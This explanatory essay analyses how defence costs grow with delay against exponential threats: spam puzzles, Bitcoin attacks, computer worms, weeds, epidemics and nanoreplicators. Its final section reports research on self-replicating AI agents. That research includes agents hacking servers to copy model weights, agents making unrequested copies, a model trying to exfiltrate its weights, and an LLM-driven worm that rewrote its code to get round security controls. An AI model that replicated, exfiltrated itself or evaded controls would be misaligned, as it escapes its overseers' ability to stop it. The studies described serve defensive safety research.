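Laurie and Clayton then looked at a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two daily limits would have stopped 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of customers from sending all their mail. But many people switched on their computers only briefly, and hourly versions of the limits would have affected 5 and 13 per cent. Raising the difficulty further would have hurt honest senders in the same proportion as spammers, so the defender could not have gained an exponential advantage.

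Back objected that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only for their first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring a puzzle only for messages that a filter flags as likely spam. Both ideas depend on another way of telling honest senders from spammers, and the puzzle then matters only for the doubtful cases. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork also agreed that hijacked machines had made the original scheme unusable.

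### Bitcoin's security bill

Bitcoin's miners protect its record of payments by solving a puzzle like Hashcash. About every ten minutes, one of them solves it, adds a new block of payments to the record and earns a reward. If two versions of the record exist, the network accepts the one that took more computation to produce. An attacker could pay for something, receive it, and then publish a version that took more computation but leaves out the payment.

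Bitcoin's security grows exponentially with the number of blocks a merchant waits for, as long as the attacker has a minority of the computing power. If the attacker has a share q of the total and is z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q))ᶻ. An attacker with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind has a one in 531,441 chance. Each time the merchant waits for one more block, about ten minutes, that attacker's chance becomes nine times smaller. But an attacker with a majority eventually catches up, however long the merchant waits.

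The cost of obtaining a majority is the subject of Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*. The argument has three steps:

1. Miners add machines until their costs equal their rewards. If N machines each cost e to run for the time it takes to add a block, and the reward per block is P, then N × e = P.
2. An outsider needs slightly more than N machines for a majority. If the attack lasts d blocks and is worth V, it is unprofitable only if N × e × d > V.
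3. Together these give P × d > V. The rewards paid to miners during the time an attack would take must exceed what the attacker could gain.

If the possible gain from an attack grows 1,000-fold, the rewards paid to miners must grow 1,000-fold too. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) puts miners' average income in recent years at $36 million a day. If an attack takes a day, this deters attacks worth up to about $36 million. Deterring an attack worth $36 billion would cost $36 billion a day, or about $13 trillion a year. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had made the point informally in 2016, writing that the costs of attack and defence "are at a 1:1 ratio". By contrast, in an example from Chicago Booth, someone who replaces a $1,000 painting with a $1 million one may buy an alarm but is unlikely to spend 1,000 times as much on security.

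The rate may be even worse for the defender, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the new record. Budish shows that in the ideal case, where the attacker's machines are as efficient as the miners' and the currency keeps its value, these rewards cover the whole cost of the attack.

Attackers have done this to smaller currencies, including an $18 million attack on Bitcoin Gold in May 2018, but not to Bitcoin. Budish argues that this is because Bitcoin's mining chips are useless for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's machines would lose their value, which could raise the cost of attacking by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Specialised chips, which weaken password hashing, would then protect Bitcoin. But this protection works only if an attack would make the currency collapse, and anyone who stood to profit from a collapse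 would have a reason to cause one.

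## Replicators: what waiting costs

A defender pays for delay against a replicator in much the same way as a password guesser pays for extra characters. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, while a fraction r of all copies disappears each day, either by itself or because somebody removes it. The number of copies I then changes at the rate

dI/dt = (b − r) × I,

so after t days it has gone from I₀ to

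I(t) = I₀ × e^((b − r)t).

The replicator population doubles every ln 2/(b − r) days, or about 0.69/(b − r). With b at 0.8 and r at 0.1, the doubling time is almost exactly one day.

If removing a copy costs $100 and the defender can clear them all at once, a single copy left alone for ten doubling times costs about $102,000 to clear up. After twenty doubling times, it costs about $105 million. If the copies can mutate, delay also increases the risk that one will get past the defence, because each copy is another guess.

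Few defenders can remove every copy at once. Suppose a team can remove at most 70 copies a day, and each copy would otherwise add 0.7 copies a day. The team breaks even at 100 copies. With 90 copies, 63 new ones appear each day and the team catches up. With 110, 77 appear, so the team falls further behind every day and can't finish the job without more people. A team twice as large can cope with 200 copies, which lets it start one day later. To start ten days later, the defender needs about a thousand times as many people.

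### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Detecting an outbreak one doubling time earlier takes about twice as many random samples, because there are half as many copies to find. In a town of a million people, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case requires about 3,000 random tests if 1,000 people have the disease, 6,000 if 500 have it and 30,000 if 100 have it. If only the first person has it, the same chance requires testing 950,000 people.

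Sewage makes sampling cheaper, because one bottle can contain traces from thousands of people. Metagenomic sequencing reads random fragments of all the genetic material in such a sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody was looking for. Suppose one fragment in 100 million comes from the virus when 1 per cent of people have it, 100 such fragments are enough to recognise it, and reading a billion fragments costs $1,000. (These are round numbers for illustration, and viruses differ widely in how much of them reaches the sewers.)

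| Share of people with the virus | Fragments to read | Cost per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 billion | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | 20 billion | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 trillion | $1 million |

The defender must pay for surveillance constantly, since nobody knows when an outbreak will start, but delay does damage only when there is an outbreak. If x copies are present when the defender notices, surveillance costs A/x a year and the expected damage is B × x a year, for some constants A and B. Their total is lowest at x = √(A/B), where the two are equal, at √(A × B) each.

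For example, suppose that noticing at 1,000 copies costs $1 million a year, and that one outbreak a year does $1,000 of damage for each copy present at that point. The defender should then notice at 1,000 copies and accept $1 million of damage. If each copy does $100,000 of damage instead, the defender should notice at 100 copies, and surveillance and damage will cost $10 million each. The damage per copy is a hundred times higher, but the total cost is only ten times higher. In general, the total cost grows as the square root of the damage per copy, even though surveillance and damage costs are both exponential in time.

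### When copies disappear faster than they appear

If r is larger than b, the same equation describes decay. The ratio b/r is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies one copy makes before it disappears. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Small differences in R near 1 have large effects. After 50 generations, a population of 1,000 copies grows to about 117,000 at R = 1.1 and shrinks to about five at R = 0.9.

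A defender who keeps R below 1 in advance limits the damage even if nobody notices the first copy. That copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting itself. The average is two copies if R is 0.5, ten if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99.

Sterilisation kills microbes faster than they can multiply. At 121°C, heat kills about 90 per cent of the remaining botulism spores every 0.2 minutes. Food canners traditionally allow for twelve tenfold reductions, which take about two and a half minutes. A can with a thousand times as many spores needs only three more reductions, or about 0.6 minutes more. The heating time grows with the logarithm of the number of spores because the heat reaches all of them at once.

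Removing copies costs more when people have to search for them. If each sweep of a forest finds 90 per cent of the remaining weeds, three sweeps reduce 1,000 plants to one. The first sweep removes 900 plants, the second 90 and the third nine. If every sweep costs the same, removing a plant in the third costs 100 times as much as in the first.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Estimates of recovery costs for the worm and its later variants exceeded $2.6 billion. The number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that speed, going from one machine to 360,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, or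 11.4 hours, so simple exponential growth comes fairly close to the reported 14 hours.

Repairs were too slow to matter during those hours. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, so r was close to zero, and the worm slowed down only because it ran out of new machines. If i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i),

where β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Under this equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines doubles in every doubling time, but the number of infected machines doubles only at first:

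| Share infected | Share one doubling time later | Increase in infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2-fold |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 67% | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 95% | 1.05-fold |

Code Red went through about 15 of its roughly 18 doublings before it had infected a tenth of the vulnerable machines. The exponential phase therefore covered most of the time in which a defender could still have prevented most of the damage. Growth does eventually saturate, and once most of the machines are infected, waiting longer adds few new victims.

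Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, left almost no such time. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, as the same team reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. In the early phase, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second to random addresses, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm*.

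The doubling time follows from these figures. About 75,000 of the 2³² internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so one packet in 57,000 reached a target, and each infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of ten seconds, close to the measured one.

Within about three minutes, the infected machines were sending 55 million packets a second and had filled so much of the network that growth slowed. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. If Slammer had kept doubling at its initial rate for an hour, it would have doubled more than 400 times and produced more copies than there are atoms in the visible universe. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines, though the true number was probably higher. Blocking the worm after 15 minutes would have prevented hardly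 more infections than blocking it after an hour did. A Microsoft patch that had been available for about six months prevented infection completely.

### How fast a quarantine has to act

Moore and colleagues simulated two ways to contain a worm like Code Red. Each infected machine sends ten probes a second to random addresses, and 360,000 of the 2³² addresses are vulnerable, so it finds a victim about every 20 minutes. (The simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes, faster than the real one.)

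Under blacklisting, every machine ignores traffic from addresses on a shared list of infected machines. This kept the worm below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for a day if each infected machine went on the list within 20 minutes. At a delay of 20 minutes, the reproduction number, which is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects, is 1. It is 0.5 at ten minutes and 1.5 at 30 minutes.

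Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code. It could start as late as two hours after the first infection and still achieve the same result. Blacklisting has to identify infected machines one at a time, but a content filter can stop every copy of the worm using a single description. This advantage disappears if the worm rewrites itself so thoroughly that each copy needs its own description.

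The WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $11, which stopped most of the spread. This didn't restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, but stopping new infections would have cost the same with a thousand copies or a billion.

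Faster worms shorten the time available to react roughly in proportion. Moore and colleagues found that, to keep a worm that sends 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10 per cent of machines, a filter has to react within 18 minutes and a blacklist within three. At 1,000 probes a second, even a filter has only about two minutes.

All these deadlines assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation, the 100 best-connected internet providers installed filters, which covered 98.9 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 per cent of the machines within a day, even when the filters reacted in less than a second. Nobody repairs infected machines in this simulation, so the worm keeps spreading along the unfiltered routes. If those routes were evenly spread, the worm's doubling time would rise from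 about 90 seconds to a little over two hours, which still allows about 11 doublings in a day.

Limits on how quickly a machine may contact new addresses also give the defender more time per doubling without stopping the worm's exponential growth. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, calculate that such limits halve a worm's speed if half of all machines have them, and cut it to a tenth if 90 per cent do.

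Adding randomness to each machine can slow a worm much more. Many attacks depend on knowing where a program stores things in memory, and the operating system can shuffle those locations. If each attempt then succeeds with probability p, the worm spreads 1/p times more slowly in Brumley and colleagues' model. Sixteen random bits on every vulnerable machine would have stretched Slammer's doubling time from 8.5 seconds to more than six days. Each further bit would double that time again, just as each extra bit in a random key doubles the time needed to guess it.

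This defence works only if the worm moves on after each failure. Brumley and colleagues also designed "brute-force worms" to exploit this weakness. A worm that can recognise a vulnerable machine and keep attacking it needs at most 65,536 guesses if the layout stays the same, which takes about 16 seconds at Slammer's average speed.

Defenders can also use replication. *A First Look at Peer-to-Peer Worms*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, considers file-sharing networks in which a few "guardian" machines can detect any worm. When the worm reaches a guardian, the guardian sends its neighbours an alert that makes them immune, and the neighbours pass the alert on as fast as the worm spreads. In this model, a machine becomes infected only if no guardian is on the shortest path to it from the first victim.

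A small share of guardians is therefore not enough in a well-connected network. If 5 per cent of machines are guardians and a typical machine is six links from the first victim, the worm infects about 74 per cent of machines at that distance. If half are guardians, it infects less than 2 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, guardians were more effective when placed on the best-connected machines. Worms that started with a long list of addresses infected more machines, because they reached many of them before the first alert.

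### Weeds that outgrow the budget

Weeds spread slowly enough for a defender to choose when to act, and the timing seems to matter a great deal. In 2002 Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weeds that officials in California were trying to eradicate. The officials had eradicated 24. They usually succeeded with infestations smaller than one hectare, but with only about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. They had eradicated none of the larger ones.

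New Zealand's record is worse. Its Department of Conservation had begun 111 weed programmes, and four had succeeded, according to *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*. All four covered less than a hectare, although many other programmes of that size had not succeeded. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, lists the infested area among the main things to consider before attempting eradication.

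Yet the cost of a successful eradication grows much more slowly than the infested area. In *Eradication of Exotic Weeds in Australia*, Hester, Odom and colleagues (2004) report an average cost of $9,000 for two infestations of about half a hectare, $133,200 for one of 50 hectares and $494,600 for one of about 2,200 hectares. From the smallest to the largest, the area increases 4,400-fold but the cost only 55-fold. These are only four programmes against different weeds, but larger datasets also show economies of scale. For mammals and land plants, the cost per square kilometre falls by about 10 per cent each time the area doubles, so the total cost rises about 1.8-fold.

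Such figures understate the cost of delay because they leave out the programmes that failed. Three unfinished Australian programmes against infestations of between 1 and 100 hectares had already cost $15.5 million on average, more than 100 times as much as the successful one in that range. The successful 2,200-hectare programme also had unusual advantages. Farmers had sown the weed, kochia, on purpose, so officials knew where to look. Kochia spreads when dead plants roll in the wind and scatter their seeds, but fences stopped many of these plants.

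The area of a weed patch doesn't usually grow exponentially for long, either. If its edge advances at a constant speed, the area grows with the square of time. Waiting twice as long then quadruples the area, which makes eradication about 3.2 times as expensive at 1.8-fold per doubling of area. Seeds that travel on vehicles or in moved soil can start new patches and speed up the spread. One patch of seroty weed in the Australian records grew from 10 square metres in 1962 to 230 by May 1963, doubling about 4.5 times. By the time the eradication campaign began, it had doubled only another 4.4 times, to half a hectare, and one new patch had appeared on a roadside a kilometre away.

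Even so, Queensland did not get rid of seroty weed until 1980, 18 years after its discovery. Weed seeds can survive in the soil for years, so a team has to keep searching places where no plants are visible. Each of these searches costs about as much as searching a field with a few plants in it.

### The last cases of smallpox and polio

The final stage of the smallpox campaign required the same kind of search. Health workers kept R below 1 without vaccinating everyone by looking for every remaining case and vaccinating the people around it. In India, more than 100,000 workers visited about 100 million homes in each of the later searches. The country had its last case in May 1975, and the searches continued for two more years to confirm that the disease was gone. The worldwide campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1980.

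Smallpox was easy to find because almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects, so a health service that watches for paralysis will typically notice an outbreak when about 200 people have had the virus, seven or eight doublings after the first infection. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak sooner. A polio campaign can't rely on finding cases, so it has to vaccinate children wherever the virus might return, and the cost depends on the number of children.

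Cost per case therefore rises enormously as polio declines. There were an estimated 350,000 cases of paralysis in 1988 and only six from the wild virus in 2021. At roughly $1 billion a year, the eradication programme was spending more than $150 million per wild case. In 2024 there were 99 wild cases, so the cost per case fell to about $10 million, a 16-fold improvement by this measure even though the programme was doing much worse.

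The number of cases prevented is a better unit. Divided by 350,000 cases a year, $1 billion comes to about $3,000 per case prevented, excluding routine vaccination. Going from one case to none also has a benefit that earlier reductions lack, because the defender can then stop paying. After smallpox was eradicated, countries could stop vaccinating against it, which saved them more each year than the whole campaign had cost.

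### Machines that build copies of themselves

Physical replicators built by people could in principle multiply faster than weeds and consume more kinds of material. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine, still hypothetical, that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials long before then.

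As a defence, Drexler proposed "active shields", a permanent population of defensive machines that would work somewhat like an immune system. Because they would already be everywhere, they could attack a dangerous replicator while it was still rare. But the shield might also attack the wrong things. Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004), by a novelist who had written about the subject, calls the idea "seemingly suicidal". The computer scientist Bill Joy also considered such a shield far too dangerous to deploy.

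In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly replicators could consume all life on Earth. They would be limited by the available energy and chemical elements, by how fast they could spread and by the heat they gave off. Converting living matter into machines would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, most of which would end up as heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would find them early enough for a defence to work.

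A ceiling on heat also makes growth linear once replicators produce as much heat as they can without being noticed, because they can then convert only a fixed mass each day. Replicators that ignored the ceiling would give little warning through heat alone. If they kept doubling every 1,000 seconds, their heat would rise from a thousandth of its final level to that level in less than three hours.

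Movement is a firmer limit. Replicators that started in one place and spread at ten metres a second would need about 23 days to reach the other side of the world, however fast they copied themselves. Attackers could avoid this delay by releasing replicators in many places at once.

Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who invented the puzzle scheme for exchanging keys, argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective defences should be feasible but would take a lot of work to develop. They oppose banning the underlying research because they expect a ban to fail and to hold back responsible developers most. Their argument depends on the defence being ready before anyone releases a replicator, because replicators that double in number every 1,000 seconds would double 86 times during a one-day delay.

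Drexler later came to think that nobody needed to build such replicators. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that a tiny factory can make other factories without being able to move around or feed on natural materials. If each factory needs a special supply of chemicals and instructions from outside, cutting off either stops every copy at once. This design makes a runaway accident very unlikely, but it doesn't prevent someone from building a free-living replicator on purpose.

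## Self-replicating AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer and choose the next command based on the results. An agent can replicate in two ways. It can copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, to another machine and run the model there. Or it can copy only the text files that hold its instructions and memories, and let the new copy use a model that a company hosts elsewhere.

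Copying the text files that define an agent involves far less data than copying a model's weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with weights of about 119 gigabytes. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 online essay, puts the files that define one agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, at about 50 kilobytes. At an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, the weights would take 26 hours to send and the text files a fraction of a second.

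The two kinds of agent also need different things to keep running:

| | Weight-copying agent | Text-file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A server with at least one powerful graphics chip | Any small server, plus a model hosted elsewhere |
| Access | Control of that server | Accounts with a hosting company and a model provider |
| Money | $1 to $8 an hour if it rents the server, nothing if it has hijacked one | Hosting, which may be free, and fees for using the model |
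| Who can cut it off | The server's owner, or the cloud or network company | The hosting company, the model provider or a payment company |

An agent that copies only its text files is a little like Drexler and Phoenix's tiny factory, which stops working when its supplies stop. If every copy uses the same company's model, that company can stop them all. An agent that copies its own model weights has no such supplier, so somebody has to find and clear each machine it runs on.

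### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four stages: obtaining computing power and money, getting the model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

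AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on RepliBench, the institute's set of replication tests, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The best models were good at obtaining computing and money but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate. RepliBench scores each task separately, but a real replicator must complete them all. If each of four stages worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 13 per cent of the time.

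Air and colleagues, who work with the non-profit Palisade Research, tested the stages together. They asked an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. Each server was deliberately weak, with one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack and made sure that the server had suitable chips.

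| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights instead. The percentages also leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent. But refusals are a weak safeguard in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

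Breaking in was easier than getting a copy to work, as expected with such weak targets. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 therefore improved on Opus 4 almost entirely by installing the copied model more successfully.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another on a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one on a server in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help. The researchers had prepared only one target for each step, so the chain grew by one machine at a time. If every instance had made one new copy in each round, there would have been eight instances after three rounds instead of four.

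### Extra copies that nobody asked for

These tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a group of servers, and gave each model ten trials in each of two situations.

In the first situation, the service had too many requests to handle, and the agent had to restore normal speed. Adding a few copies of the service was a sensible solution, so the researchers counted how often an agent made more than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, while Qwen-2.5-72B did in all ten trials and made 66 copies in total. In the second situation, an automatic process kept shutting copies down, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten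 trials, and Qwen-2.5-72B in none.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which seems too strong. The agents had permission to manage the servers and were told in the second situation to ensure "uninterrupted service availability", so they may have made extra copies only as a clumsy way of obeying. The proprietary models also ran on their developers' computers throughout, so their agents copied no weights.

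The evidence that agents copy themselves to survive is also weak. When the researchers forbade OpenAI's o4-mini to use the servers' resources, it made copies in two of ten trials. When they also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In other experiments, models have tried to escape, but under unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

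### A worm that works out its own attacks

A conventional worm such as Slammer or WannaCry carries a fixed set of attacks, so a patch for the flaws it exploits stops it. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that instead uses an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, to examine each machine, identify possible flaws and write an attack. If the attack fails, the agent tries a different one, and other copies may later try the same machine.

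The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it installed itself on 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. In 954 attempts, the worm identified the right flaw 785 times, took full control 346 times and installed a working copy of itself 306 times. When it identified the flaw but still failed, the cause was usually a mistake in the attack code.

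This network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one deliberately planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the worm would find the few weak machines in a well-protected network, or how long it would last once somebody was looking for it.

The experiment does show why a single patch would not be enough to stop an adaptive worm. Suppose a network has ten flaws, each on a different tenth of its machines. Patching one flaw everywhere stops a worm that uses only that flaw, but an adaptive worm loses only a tenth of its targets. An adaptive worm can also exploit new flaws without being modified. Three of the machines in the experiment had flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the agent took control in 41 of 67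 attempts.

This flexibility makes the adaptive worm much slower than Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds. The adaptive worm needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. A defender who needs a day to respond would have been too late to stop Slammer but could still prevent most of the adaptive worm's spread. Guan and colleagues expect defenders' advantage to shrink as models and chips become faster.

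They also argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing. That is true of money, but the worm's model still takes time to produce each answer. A copy on a printer or a camera cannot run the model, so it has to share the chips that already do.

The researchers ran 15 experiments at once on a shared pool of 30 graphics chips, enough for about ten simultaneous requests per experiment. The worm therefore started with more computing power than a single hijacked server would have given it, but gained none by taking over a machine that was meant to have its own chip. This may explain why the number of infected machines grew linearly at first instead of exponentially. In a separate test with real chips, where the agent already had full control of the machines, it got the model running in 22 of 32 attempts. A worm that did this regularly could grow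 exponentially, but only as fast as it found machines with suitable chips.

### What reproduction number do the tests imply?

None of these tests gives a usable reproduction number, R, because Air and colleagues prepared one target per step, and Guan and colleagues let every copy run until the end. Dividing new copies by total copies doesn't help either. Every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so any outbreak that starts from one copy gives a figure below one. In Guan and colleagues' average run, for example, 21.4 copies, including the original, produced 20.4 new ones, or 0.95 each.

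The tests do give some of the numbers needed for a rough estimate. Let a be the number of machines a copy attacks each day, f the share of them that have both an exploitable flaw and a suitable chip, and s its chance of success on such a machine. If a copy survives for L days on average, then

R = a × f × s × L.

In Air and colleagues' tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a could be about 24. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time. For L, they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, based on attacks by people. The share f is unknown.

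| Suitable share of the machines attacked | New copies per copy per day | R | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 80 | Doubles every 2 hours |
| 2% | 0.16 | 1.6 | Doubles every 12 days |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.8 | Dies out |

With these assumptions, the worm spreads only if more than one in 80 of the machines it attacks is suitable. Removing copies within a day instead of ten would raise that threshold to one in eight. The true threshold could be lower, because an agent that can quickly rule out unsuitable machines won't spend an hour on each, or higher, because real servers are harder to break into than the ones in the test. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they did not test.

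Suitable chips are becoming more common. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most of them with enough memory for their model. But few of those chips are in servers that a stranger can reach over the internet, and their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

If a text-file agent has to cover its own costs, its copying rate depends on profit. Suppose a copy earns $6 a day, spends $5 on hosting and model fees, and needs $10 to start another copy. It can afford one every ten days on average, so the population doubles about once a week if nobody removes any. If the fees rise by $2 a day, every copy loses a dollar a day and the population dies out. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that people are already trying to make agents fund themselves through jobs, bets and new cryptocurrencies, and that many of these attempts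 fail. An agent that uses stolen payment details can keep copying itself without making a profit until somebody cancels the card.

### Ways to stop them

The essay lists several ways to stop text-file agents. Hosting companies can shut down their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, and financial companies can block their payments. Defenders may also find security flaws in the agent software. The first three methods work on many copies at once, but an agent can get around them by moving to another host, switching to another model or using cryptocurrency. An agent that switches to an open-weight model on a machine it controls no longer depends on a model provider and is much harder to stop.

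Blocking such agents can also cut off legitimate users, because a replicating agent that does nothing obviously harmful looks like any other small program that calls a language model. A provider that filters more strictly will block more honest customers, much as harder email puzzles would have stopped honest senders along with spammers.

Weight-copying agents are easier to notice, since they move large files and keep graphics chips busy. But companies that work with AI do both every day, and Air and colleagues' agents used several methods to transfer the files. Limiting outgoing traffic would slow copying in proportion, so cutting the speed to a tenth would make each transfer take ten times as long. This could help protect a private model, but it would be less effective against an open-weight one, because the new machine can download the weights from a public website, as some agents in the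 test did.

Guan and colleagues recommend that companies divide their networks into small sections and check every request for access, even from machines already inside. Both measures reduce the number of targets each copy can reach, whichever flaw it uses. The researchers also suggest having similar agents search for weaknesses first, so that companies can fix them.

Clearing infected machines is harder if the copies cooperate. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies share stolen passwords and can break back into a machine that somebody has cleaned but not fixed. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) adds that shutting down one infected computer is not enough if working copies exist elsewhere. Ordinary malware already causes this problem. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, which eight countries shut down in 2021 by seizing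 servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year.

A built-in off switch would be unreliable in a self-replicating AI agent. WannaCry's off switch worked because every copy checked the same web address. But Guan and colleagues' agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, in some cases to get round security controls on the machine. Guan and colleagues therefore put all the controls that confined the experiment outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them.

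### RAND's last resorts

If these measures failed and copies spread worldwide, a government might consider stopping all the copies at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. All three are meant for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, which would be far more dangerous than any system in the tests above.

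The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, ordinary buildings might protect many computers, and damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

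The second option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the main servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Turning these servers off would make most names stop working after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses in advance. Shutting down the largest network companies would have more effect, but many are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is impossible in practice, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some of the cables could still disrupt most traffic. People would lose access to payment systems, public safety systems and much else, and the copies of the AI already running would remain.

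The third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. This would do less collateral damage, but Vermeer considers it speculative and warns that these programs might also escape control, an objection similar to the one raised against Drexler's active shields. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

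The price of these options hardly depends on the number of copies, so none of them involves an expense that doubles with each doubling time. Waiting would add little to the cost of an internet shutdown. But the fixed price is so high that a shutdown makes sense only after cheaper measures have failed, and those are the ones that become more expensive with delay. (Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would cost much less if the copies were still in a few known places.)

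A government would also need to establish who or what was responsible for an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found that they needed to do this first.

### Would they evolve?

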